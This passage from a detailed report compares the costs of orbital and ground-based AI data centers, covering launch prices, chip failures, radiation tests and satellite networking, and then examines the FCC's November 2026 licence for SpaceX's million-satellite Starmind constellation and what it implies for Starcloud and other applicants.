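At $1,500 per kilogram, launch alone would cost more than the money available for each satellite. At $200 per kilogram, Starcloud would have about $0.6 million to $2.6 million left to build each satellite, before buying chips. The solar array would cost about $240,000 at the price Forethought assumes for mass-produced silicon panels, or $1 million at the lowest price Gaalema and colleagues give.

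### Google's launch-price threshold

Google's engineers similarly compared launch and electricity costs for Project Suncatcher in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. As a stand-in for a data-center satellite, they used a Starlink satellite, which weighs 575 kg and, they estimated from the size of its panels, can generate 28 kW. Spread over five years, its launch cost is about $14,700 per kilowatt per year at $3,600 per kilogram, and $810 at $200 per kilogram. US data centers pay about $570 to $3,000 a year for the electricity to run one kilowatt of equipment. The engineers concluded that at $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about as much as power does on the ground.

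They stressed that this was not a full economic analysis. It omits the cost of building the satellite, and 28 kW is the panels' peak output, which is more than a Starlink can supply all day.

To estimate when launch might get that cheap, they looked at SpaceX's past prices, which fell by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled:

price = $1,800 × 0.8ⁿ

Here $1,800 is the price per kilogram when Falcon Heavy was introduced, and n is the number of doublings since then. Reaching $200 takes almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes of cargo. At 200 tonnes per flight, SpaceX would need about 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year until about 2035. Starship released about 50 tonnes on each of its first two orbital flights, and at that rate SpaceX would need about 7,400 flights.

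The engineers also estimated Starship's costs directly. If every part flew ten times, a launch would cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram. Even with a 75% profit margin, the price would be under $250. Prices could fall faster under this method than under the first, but this method relies on SpaceX's targets for a version of Starship that has not flown.

### The full-cost studies

Forethought's study is the most favorable to orbital data centers. It compares the cost of 1 GW of computing over five years and includes $25.6 billion for chips and servers in every case.

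| Location and power | Cost of 1 GW for five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels and gas turbines | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware, so launch prices account for only part of the difference.

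*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the cost of a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips in orbit and on the ground, using 2026 technology. The chips and servers cost about $1 million in both cases. Everything else costs $3.1 million in orbit, including $1.6 million for launch, and about $0.4 million on the ground. Running one chip for an hour costs $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Allowing for spare chips and interruptions from radiation raises those figures to $10.91 and $2.49.

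In *Space-Based Data Centers*, Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy BCG estimate that a data center costs $660 million to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years in orbit, against $230 million to $300 million on the ground. They attribute about half of the orbital cost to chips. That half alone is more than the whole cost on the ground, so they must assume that an operator in orbit buys many more chips, or much more expensive ones. Launch makes up about a fifth of the orbital cost, so by their figures orbit would still cost about twice as much if launches were free.

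TechTarget describes a public cost model by Andrew McCalip of spacecraft maker Varda Space Industries. In July 2026, the model's estimate for 1 GW over five years was $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. The ground figure is well below Forethought's price for the chips alone, so the model probably leaves them out. Adding $25.6 billion for chips to both sides would cut the ratio of orbital to ground cost from 3.2 to about 1.8. Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid*, which assumes equal chip costs, finds that a 100 MW constellation would cost about 50% more than a data center on the ground.

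| Study | Orbital cost as a multiple of ground cost | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 1.3 at $250 per kg, 0.9 at $100 | Competitive in three to five years if Starship stays on track |
| Nishball and colleagues | 3.6 in 2026, or 4.4 with spares and interruptions | Equal around 2040, or nearly so in the early 2030s if building on the ground stalls |
| Elbert and colleagues | 2.5 to 3 in 2026 | About 1.5 within ten years, and 1.1 to 1.2 at best |
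| Bain & Company | About 1.5 in 2026 | Large-scale use could begin in the early 2030s |

Only Forethought's forecast leaves room for Starcloud's claim about this decade, and only at the early end of its range.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about weight per kilowatt. Elbert and colleagues' launch cost implies about 20 kg, and Nishball and colleagues' implies about 33 kg. Starcloud expects 15 kg. At Turyshev's middle value of 40 kg, an operator can spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launch combined to match the purchase price of a ground facility. SpaceX's list price for a full Falcon 9 is about $3,360 per kilogram for launch alone.

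Even that allowance is generous, because it compares the purchase prices of a satellite and a building that lasts three times as long. In Nishball and colleagues' example, everything except the chips and servers costs about eight times as much to buy for orbit as for the ground. When the purchase price is spread over the equipment's useful life, the monthly cost is 18 times as high.

Forethought's $100 per kilogram is close to its estimate of what a launch would cost SpaceX if each stage of Starship flew ten times. Starcloud, however, would have to pay SpaceX's price, which includes a profit. With a 75% margin, the upper estimate used by Google's engineers, a cost of $93 per kilogram becomes a price of about $370. SpaceX's own satellites could therefore become competitive years before Starcloud's, even if the satellites were identical.

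### Why chips change the sum

In Forethought's $100 case, chips and servers cost $25.60 per watt, which is 73% of the total and almost ten times the cost of five years of electricity. Small losses of computing time can therefore cancel the saving on power. If chips in orbit did 10% less work over their lives than the same chips on the ground, the loss would be worth about $2.56 per watt, nearly all of the $2.63 saved. A six-month delay between buying the chips and switching them on in orbit would cost about the same, assuming they lose their value evenly over five years.

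Starcloud has decided not to run the computers on batteries, and at 600 km its chips would be in shadow for about 4% of the year. This would also waste about $1 per watt over five years, almost 40% of the saving on electricity.

Failed chips add to the cost because nobody can replace them. On the ground, a technician swaps in a new chip and the building, power supply and cooling go on being useful. In orbit, part of the satellite's solar array and radiator then has nothing to do. Turyshev gives a formula for the resulting increase in the cost of each unit of computing:

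increase factor = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the share of chips lost each year and T is the satellite's planned life in years. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, which leaves 38% dead after five years, and raises the cost of everything except the chips by 38%. That is probably too much, because most of the failed chips would have worked for several years. At the same failure rate, Turyshev's formula gives an increase of about 25%. Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6% of chips on the ground need human attention each year, and using that rate in the formula would give an increase of 8 to 16%. No one knows the failure rate for large numbers of modern AI chips in orbit.

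Johnston seems too pessimistic in saying that failures even 10% more frequent than on Earth would cancel the energy savings. Raising the failure rate by 10%, from 5% to 5.5% a year, would cost only about $0.27 per watt. His claim holds if he meant losing 10% of the chips' output.

Chips also lose value as better ones appear, and Turyshev adds this loss to λ. If 10% of the hardware fails each year and newer chips reduce the value of the rest by 20% a year, the factor rises from 1.27 to 1.93. But chips on the ground lose value just as fast, and the same formula gives a factor of 1.58 for them if none fail. Orbit's disadvantage relative to the ground is therefore about 22%, plus the cost of discarding the solar panels and radiators along with the old chips.

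### Google's radiation test

Google's engineers also tested whether radiation would shorten a chip's life. They fired protons from a cyclotron in California at one of the company's Trillium AI chips and its host computer while both were running. They expected a chip behind 10 mm of aluminum to receive about 150 rads a year in orbit, or 750 over five years. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and one chip survived 15,000 rads without permanent damage from the accumulated dose.

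Bit flips were more of a problem. The chip gave a wrong result without reporting an error about once for every 17 rads of radiation, or nine times a year in orbit. A chip that answers one request a second would make about one such error in 3 million answers, a rate Google's engineers considered acceptable. In a training run on 10,000 chips, an error would occur about every six minutes. Some of these errors might do no harm, but the engineers said their effect on training needed more study.

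The result is encouraging for inference near 650 km, the altitude Google studied, but Starcloud's highest shell would reach 850 km. Forethought estimates a dose of 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year at 800 km behind the same shielding, so within one or two years a chip there could reach the dose at which Google saw memory problems. Starcloud could use thicker shielding, but Forethought's figures imply that a 20 mm shield would weigh about 400 kg, or 13% of Starcloud-3's planned mass.

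### Why training needs faster links

Training a large model across thousands of satellites would be hard even with perfect chips. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) compared training a trillion-parameter model on 8,000 data-center racks with training it on 8,000 satellites, each with about as much computing power as one rack.

In the usual method, each rack holds a copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of text, here about a million tokens, to calculate how each parameter should change. All the racks then have to average their results before any can start the next batch.

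Each batch takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, which the 8,000 racks can do in 3 milliseconds. The averaging moves about 12 terabytes between one half of the machines and the other. How long this takes depends on the bisection bandwidth, the combined capacity of the links between the two halves. On the ground, each rack has 72 fast links into a network of switches. Van Berkel assumes that each satellite in orbit has a 100-gigabit laser link to each of four neighbors in a flat formation, or six in a cube.

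| Network | Bisection bandwidth | Time to move 12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 racks on the ground | 28,800 terabytes a second | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 8,000 satellites in a cube | 10 terabytes a second | 1.2 seconds |
| 8,000 satellites in a flat formation | 2.25 terabytes a second | 5.3 seconds |

The satellites would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, and training would take roughly 400 to 1,800 times as long. Van Berkel calls the model crude and roughly estimates that training would cost over 100 times as much. Larger batches would help, because they add calculations without adding data to exchange. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for Llama 3.1. At that size, the satellites would be about 25 to 110 times slower, still far too slow to compete.

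Faster lasers could change this. Google's engineers think links of about 10 terabits a second are possible, a hundred times as fast as van Berkel assumes. They have sent 0.8 terabits a second each way over a short distance in the laboratory. The 10-terabit links would need far more light at the receiver than today's long-range links, and a laser beam spreads out as it travels, so the satellites would have to fly close together. Google's example has 81 satellites within 1 km of a central one, with neighbors 100 to 200 metres apart.

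With 10-terabit links and the larger batches, the cube of satellites could exchange its data in less time than the calculations take. Operators would still have to hold thousands of satellites in formation, aim tens of thousands of lasers and work around failures. Van Berkel thinks even ten years is optimistic for competitive training in orbit. Starcloud has ruled out flying its satellites close together, and the Starlink lasers it has ordered run at a quarter of the speed he assumed.

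Inference on single satellites avoids most of this, and van Berkel calls its prospects promising. Gaalema and colleagues take the same approach and connect neighboring panels with half-metre copper links that carry 800 gigabits a second.

### Which work suits orbit

Turyshev compares kinds of computing work by how much data they exchange with the ground per kilowatt-hour. On a 200 kW satellite, Starcloud's planned 25-gigabit-per-second link could carry at most about 56 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing, which is far more than chatbot text needs.

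Data charges could also outweigh the savings on electricity. If a relay network charged one cent per gigabyte, a job that exchanged 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour would cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in data charges, more than twice the 6 cents it saved on electricity. Programs that constantly read from storage on Earth are therefore poor candidates. Long simulations and video rendering are better candidates if the files they need are already in orbit.

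The strongest case for computing in orbit is processing data that satellites collect. Turyshev and *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) both take this view and consider orbit uncompetitive for general computing at present. Elbert and colleagues also see a case for processing government data that must not cross foreign networks and for running inference that can wait. They would keep interactive assistants on the ground because of the delay, but that seems too strict for chatbots, whose users would hardly notice it.

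In *When to compute in space*, Thummala and Falco (2025) propose a more formal way to choose a location. They first exclude any location that misses a fixed requirement, such as a maximum delay. They then score the rest from 0 to 1 on cost, reliability, power and other measures, and take a weighted average, with a penalty for missing data. For a training job loosely based on Suncatcher, the ground scored 0.784 and orbit 0.675. For detecting intruders in a spacecraft's systems, the ground was excluded because it missed the time limit, and an orbital data center beat the spacecraft's own computer by 0.745 to 0.742.

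These scores do not show which location is cheaper. The training example uses invented figures, including a cost of $10 per unit of work in orbit and $12 on the ground. Orbit still scored lower overall, mainly because the ground did better on speed and reliability.

### Waiting for the grid

The companies' best answer to these studies is that ground prices are irrelevant to a customer who cannot get power. Nishball and colleagues report waits of five to seven years for a grid connection in the US. During that wait, a company loses the income its chips could earn, and the cost comparisons mostly leave this out.

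But a company can generate its own power instead of waiting for the grid, as xAI did in Memphis, where it opened a data center in 122 days. In Forethought's comparison, a ground site with its own solar panels and gas turbines costs slightly less than one on the grid. Turbines have long waiting lists too and need air-pollution permits, so this option could become harder to use.

A power shortage also helps orbital data centers only if customers will pay enough. In Nishball and colleagues' model, an operator in orbit would have to rent out each chip for at least $8.64 an hour to avoid losing money at 2026 costs. They expect orbit to cost only about 30% more than the ground by the early 2030s, and a serious power shortage could then make customers willing to pay the difference. For the next few years, though, they expect the supply of chips to limit AI more than the supply of power does. When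 chips are scarce, an operator has good reason to keep them on the ground, where it can repair them.

### The companies' replies

Musk has predicted that within two to three years "the lowest-cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". His calculation assumes 100 kW per tonne, or 10 kg per kilowatt, which is lighter than Starcloud-3 and less than a third of Turyshev's lowest estimate. He also says the satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". They would not need repairs only because the operator would replace all of them about every five years.

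SpaceX was more careful in its May 2026 securities filing. According to van Berkel, the company told investors that launching 100 GW of computing a year depends on unproven technology and that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

Google presents Suncatcher as long-term research and plans to test it in orbit. Its engineers expect later designs to save weight by combining the chips, solar panels and radiator.

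Starcloud is not known to have published a cost breakdown for Starcloud-3. Forethought found the company's earlier estimates too optimistic but said it might have engineering solutions that outsiders had missed. Johnston accepts that orbital computing for users on Earth cannot be profitable at Falcon 9 launch prices, and he expects Starship to take outside customers in 2028. That would leave two or three years for Starship's price to fall far enough for Starcloud's claim about this decade to come true.

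## November 2026: the FCC approves SpaceX's system

On 25 November 2026 the FCC gave SpaceX permission to launch and operate up to one million data-center satellites, a constellation called Starmind. It was the first US license for orbital data centers. SpaceX had applied five days before Starcloud, in very similar terms, so the decision is the best available guide to what Starcloud can expect.

FCC staff issued the order, DA 26-1273, under delegated authority (the "DA" in its number), which means the commissioners did not vote on it. Objectors have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review it, and must generally do so before they can go to court.

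### What SpaceX asked for and what it got

The FCC labeled its decision "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part" in the order, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). The table compares the decision with SpaceX's request, as the FCC summarized it in February, and with Starcloud's request.

| | SpaceX's request | The FCC's decision | Starcloud's request |
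|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million | Up to 88,000 |
| Altitude | 500 to 2,000 km | Six shells between 500 and 1,002 km | 600 to 850 km |
| Orbits | Sun-synchronous, and inclined by 30 degrees | A set inclination for each shell | Dawn-dusk sun-synchronous |
| Main links | Lasers, to its own satellites and Starlink | Lasers | Lasers, to other companies' networks |
| Backup radio to the ground | 18.3 to 19.3 GHz | 18.8 to 19.3 GHz | 18.8 to 19.3 GHz |
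| Backup radio from the ground | 28.6 to 29.1 GHz | 28.6 to 29.1 GHz | 28.6 to 29.1 GHz |
| Deployment milestones | None | Four, from 2033 to 2040 | None |
| Surety bond | None | None | None |
| Disposal without re-entry | For some satellites | Deferred | Not requested |

The decision covers only half of the downlink band that SpaceX first requested. In the excluded half, from 18.3 to 18.8 GHz, US rules favor satellites in geostationary orbit, such as Viasat's. Starcloud never asked for those frequencies, so it has avoided the dispute over them.

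SpaceX may use the radio bands only for backup and emergency control signals. It gets no protection from interference, a condition Starcloud had also offered to accept. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must coordinate with present and future satellite operators in the bands and must stop transmitting at once if it causes documented harmful interference.

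SpaceX had told the FCC that normally none of its satellites would be using radio at any given time. It also warned that restrictions beyond the usual rules could cause it to lose satellites, because a satellite would need the radio only after something had gone wrong. Even so, being required to stop transmitting is a fairly ordinary condition for an unprotected user.

The FCC put off deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere. One option is to push them into a higher orbit, which would keep their metal out of the upper atmosphere but leave the satellites in space for centuries or longer. Starcloud plans to bring all its satellites down, so the FCC can decide on its application without settling this question.

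### Fourteen years to launch a million satellites

SpaceX asked for no deadlines, but the FCC set four, which SpacePolicyOnline lists as one satellite by 25 November 2033, 10% of the total by the same date in 2035, 50% by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

The last deadline is far harder to meet than the early ones. SpaceX could meet the first with a single launch. Between November 2038 and November 2040, it would have to add up to 500,000 satellites, or 250,000 a year, while also replacing old ones. If each satellite weighs 3 tonnes and each launch carries 100 tonnes, the added satellites alone would require about 7,500 launches a year, or 20 a day.

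The authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* (2026). The deadlines match those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio. Under the ITU's rules, an operator that misses the 10% deadline may keep at most ten times the number of satellites it has deployed, and one that misses the 50% deadline may keep at most twice the number deployed. If the FCC applied the same penalties and SpaceX had 5,000 Starmind satellites in November 2035, its limit would fall to 50,000.

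The license lasts 15 years, starting when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If it did so in 2028, the license would run out in 2043, three years after the final deadline.

SpaceX must also report by 1 January and 1 July each year how many satellites it has deployed, how many have communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation. These counts could give the FCC an early sign of trouble, but they may not distinguish satellites SpaceX retired on purpose from those that failed.

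### The objections

EconoTimes reports that Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon's subsidiary Kuiper Systems opposed the application. Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX's Starlink in selling satellite internet, so they had commercial as well as technical reasons to object. SpaceX filed a combined reply to its critics on 16 March.

The radio conditions address the concern about interference fairly well, because Amazon and Viasat keep their rights in the band and SpaceX has to give way to them.

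The reported conditions do less to address the objectors' concerns about debris and collisions. The FCC licensed no satellites above 1,002 km, where there is almost no air to bring down a dead one, but a satellite that fails near that limit would still stay in orbit for decades. The deadlines do not require SpaceX to show that it can operate 10,000 satellites safely before it launches 100,000.

The FCC was more cautious with SpaceX's second-generation Starlink satellites. SpaceX applied for about 30,000 in 2020, and the FCC approved 7,500 in 2022. In the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) of 9 January, the Space Bureau allowed another 7,500 and deferred a decision on the rest. Ten months later, the FCC approved up to a million data-center satellites in one step. The Secure World Foundation, which also commented on SpaceX's application, had called for a "robust technical review" of such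 systems, including their effects on the atmosphere and astronomy.

The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026) reported that the agency had voted eight weeks earlier, on 30 September, to exempt space activities from certain federal environmental rules. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. It argued that the FCC should consider optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

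The Society is right about the gap. The FCC also seems to define the public interest more broadly when it counts benefits than when it counts harms. It said that Starmind could attract investment and support US leadership in AI, neither of which has much to do with radio, but it declined to weigh the damage to telescopes. Its defense is that the Communications Act directs it to encourage "new technologies and services", a duty it cited in its July order on licensing rules. The Act has no similar instruction about the night sky.

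The same July order offers a legal basis for regulating debris. The FCC describes its space-safety rules as a way to keep radio services available, since a collision can destroy the satellites that provide them. Noise from a satellite's computers might also interrupt a radio service, because the FCC's definitions include radio astronomy among the services that use radio stations, but reflected sunlight does not. Radio astronomers therefore have a better chance than optical astronomers of winning conditions on Starcloud's license.

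### What would carry over to Starcloud

Most of the decision would apply to Starcloud with few changes. Starcloud wants the same backup frequencies that SpaceX received, on the same unprotected terms, and its satellites would orbit within SpaceX's altitude range. The FCC would also find it hard to rule that astronomy is outside its authority for a million satellites but within it for 88,000. The argument about American leadership in AI applies to both companies, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, mentioned Starmind's "competitor constellations" when he announced the approval.

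In its waiver request, SpaceX argued that its record of launching new satellite services made the benefits of its system "foreseeable rather than speculative". Starcloud has no comparable record. It has launched one satellite, while SpaceX has more than 11,000 in orbit and builds its own rockets.

SpaceX also owns Starlink, the network that would carry its data. Its promise to use almost no radio depends on laser links between its data-center satellites and Starlink. Starcloud makes the same promise but must buy relay service from another company. Starcloud's known order of Starlink lasers covers at least 25 satellites, about 0.03% of the planned constellation. If a relay company ended its contract, every Starcloud satellite using that network could need the backup radio at once. The FCC could reduce this risk by requiring proof of a relay contract before each large group of launches.

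The difference in disposal records matters more. SpaceX has brought down many old Starlink satellites, so the FCC can examine its actual failure rates. For Starcloud, the FCC has a debris report that contradicts the application's narrative on how the satellites will re-enter. That would be a good reason to approve a smaller number of Starcloud satellites first, even though the FCC did not do so for SpaceX.

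The FCC is unlikely to reject the application solely because Starcloud lacks experience. In 2003, the agency stopped checking whether satellite companies could afford their plans and relied on bonds and deadlines to discourage speculative plans. It has now waived the bond for SpaceX and set a first deadline that a company can meet with one satellite. Starcloud could probably meet that deadline too.

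### The new licensing rules

In July 2026, all three commissioners approved part 100, according to the FCC. Part 100 is the final version of the October 2025 proposal that Starcloud had quoted. Its looser milestones for companies outside a processing round come from the ITU.

SpaceX's license has the same deadlines, but its 15-year term comes from the old rules, since the default under part 100 is 20 years. The FCC therefore seems to have decided the case under the old rules, part 25, and used a waiver to apply the new deadlines early. Starcloud's application is also under the old rules, so this is good news for the company. It suggests that the FCC will not grant the full exemption Starcloud requested, but will also not hold it to the old requirement to have 44,000 satellites in orbit within six years.

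Under part 100, the FCC presumes that an application that follows the rules is in the public interest, an approach it calls "default to yes". Within 30 days, it must publish a new application or say what is missing from it. Most applications will be open for comment for 15 days. If the FCC has not acted within 60 days after the comment period ends, it must tell the company why.

Starcloud would need fewer waivers if it reapplied under these rules. It could stay out of the processing round, would owe no bond and would get the longer deadlines automatically. New forms also replace the one whose software it complained about. But withdrawing its current application would make little sense now that SpaceX has obtained most of the same relief under the old rules.

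The new rules also let a company gain priority by joining a processing round. From January to October each year, the FCC will accept applications for a round in the Ka-band and three other bands. A company that joins must post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as it launches satellites and reaches zero when 90% are in orbit. If it misses the six-year deadline, its system moves to a later round and loses priority, but the FCC no longer caps the system's size. Starcloud could afford the bond, which is about 2% of the money it has raised. But joining is probably not worthwhile, because Starcloud hardly plans to use its radio and would almost certainly miss the deadline.

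### The other applicants

The Secure World Foundation's list of planned orbital data centers includes nine companies. Five are American and need the FCC's approval. SpacePolicyOnline reported on 25 November that the agency had approved only SpaceX's application. EconoTimes reported the next day that the FCC was still reviewing the others and would decide on them under its regular procedures.

| Company | Satellites | Applied in 2026 | Status in early December 2026 |
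|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | 88,000 | 4 February | Accepted for filing on 13 March, no known decision |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | 19 March | Astronomers' objection filed in May, no known decision |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | 11 May | Accepted for filing on 12 June, no known decision |
| Orbital | 100,000 | 24 June | No known decision |

SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* (2026) gives the date for Blue Origin, which calls its system Project Sunrise. Blue Origin resembles SpaceX more than Starcloud does, because it has its own large rocket, New Glenn, and is developing its own relay network, TeraWave. But it has far less experience running satellites than SpaceX.

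Cowboy Space wants dawn-dusk orbits between 700 and 1,000 km. The FCC's notice shows that Cowboy Space asked for the same backup frequencies as Starcloud and for waivers of the same rules on processing rounds, milestones, bonds and the data form. It also wants exceptions to a rule on control signals and to the table that assigns frequencies to different uses.

Orbital, a Los Angeles startup, was five months old and had raised $5 million when Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026) described its plan. That is $50 per satellite. The company expects each satellite to provide 100 kW of computing from a solar array the size of a tennis court, for a total of 10 GW. At the white paper's cell efficiency, an array that size would produce about 78 kW before any losses. With Turyshev's allowances, 100 kW of computing needs about 565 square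 metres, more than two tennis courts.

Orbital's application shows how little a company now has to commit when it requests a very large constellation. If the FCC approves it on SpaceX's terms, Orbital would have seven years to launch one satellite and would risk no bond.

### Sharing the dawn-dusk orbits

Counting the satellites in SpaceX's license, the five systems total about 1.26 million. Roughly 17,000 satellites were in orbit in July, according to Broadband Breakfast. The companies will probably launch far fewer than they have requested, but several want the same narrow set of orbits.

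Satellites can share a dawn-dusk orbit quite safely if they all travel in the same direction. A ring at 700 km is about 44,500 km around, so it holds roughly 890 satellites spaced 50 km apart. Starcloud's 88,000 would fill 99 such rings, which would be about 2.5 km apart in height if spread between 600 and 850 km. Satellites in neighboring rings would drift past one another at only a few metres per second, so an operator would have time to correct a mistake.

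The gaps shrink quickly as more companies join. If half of SpaceX's million satellites flew in similar rings, they would need about 560 more rings, which would be less than 1 km apart if spread over SpaceX's whole approved range. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) lists each satellite as 70 to 75 metres long. Real orbits also wobble with the Earth's uneven gravity and changes in air drag, so neighboring companies would have to agree on exact heights and control them closely.

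They would also have to agree on a direction. A satellite can follow the line between day and night by crossing the equator northward at dawn and southward at dusk, or the other way round. Both directions give the same sunlight, and there is no physical reason to prefer either. But two satellites orbiting at the same height in opposite directions would meet almost head-on near the equator, at close to 15 km per second. SpaceX's request also included orbits inclined by 30 degrees, and a satellite in one of those would cross the dawn-dusk orbits at more than 8 km per second.

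The license does not give SpaceX the sole right to its six shells, but later operators still have to plan for up to a million satellites there. SpaceX can keep its permission until November 2033 without launching any. The FCC has relaxed its bonds and deadlines for data-center satellites because they claim no priority in the radio band, but a company's unused license can still make a range of altitudes harder for others to use.

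The backup radio bands could become crowded too. SpaceX, Starcloud and Cowboy Space all plan to use the same two bands, and none would have priority. This should work well on a normal day, when almost every satellite uses its lasers, but a severe solar storm could disturb many satellites at once. If one in a thousand of the three companies' satellites lost its laser links, about 1,100 would need the same frequencies.

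Part 100 already requires the companies to share their satellites' positions. The FCC could also require them to divide the altitudes among themselves and fly in the same direction. But the rules would bind only companies that need the FCC's approval, and four of the nine on the Foundation's list are foreign.

### Where Starcloud's application stands

As far as is known, Starcloud's application was still pending in early December 2026. The company continued to send information to the FCC in the autumn, including the letter of 17 September that gave the size of its satellites.

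SpaceX's case gives a rough idea of the timing. The FCC accepted that application five days after SpaceX filed it and approved it 294 days after accepting it. The FCC took more than five weeks to accept Starcloud's application, on 13 March. If it takes another 294 days, it will decide around 1 January 2027. The decision could easily take longer, because Starcloud's debris plan has more gaps and the FCC may first have to deal with challenges to SpaceX's license. It could also come sooner, because the staff have already settled most of the same legal questions.
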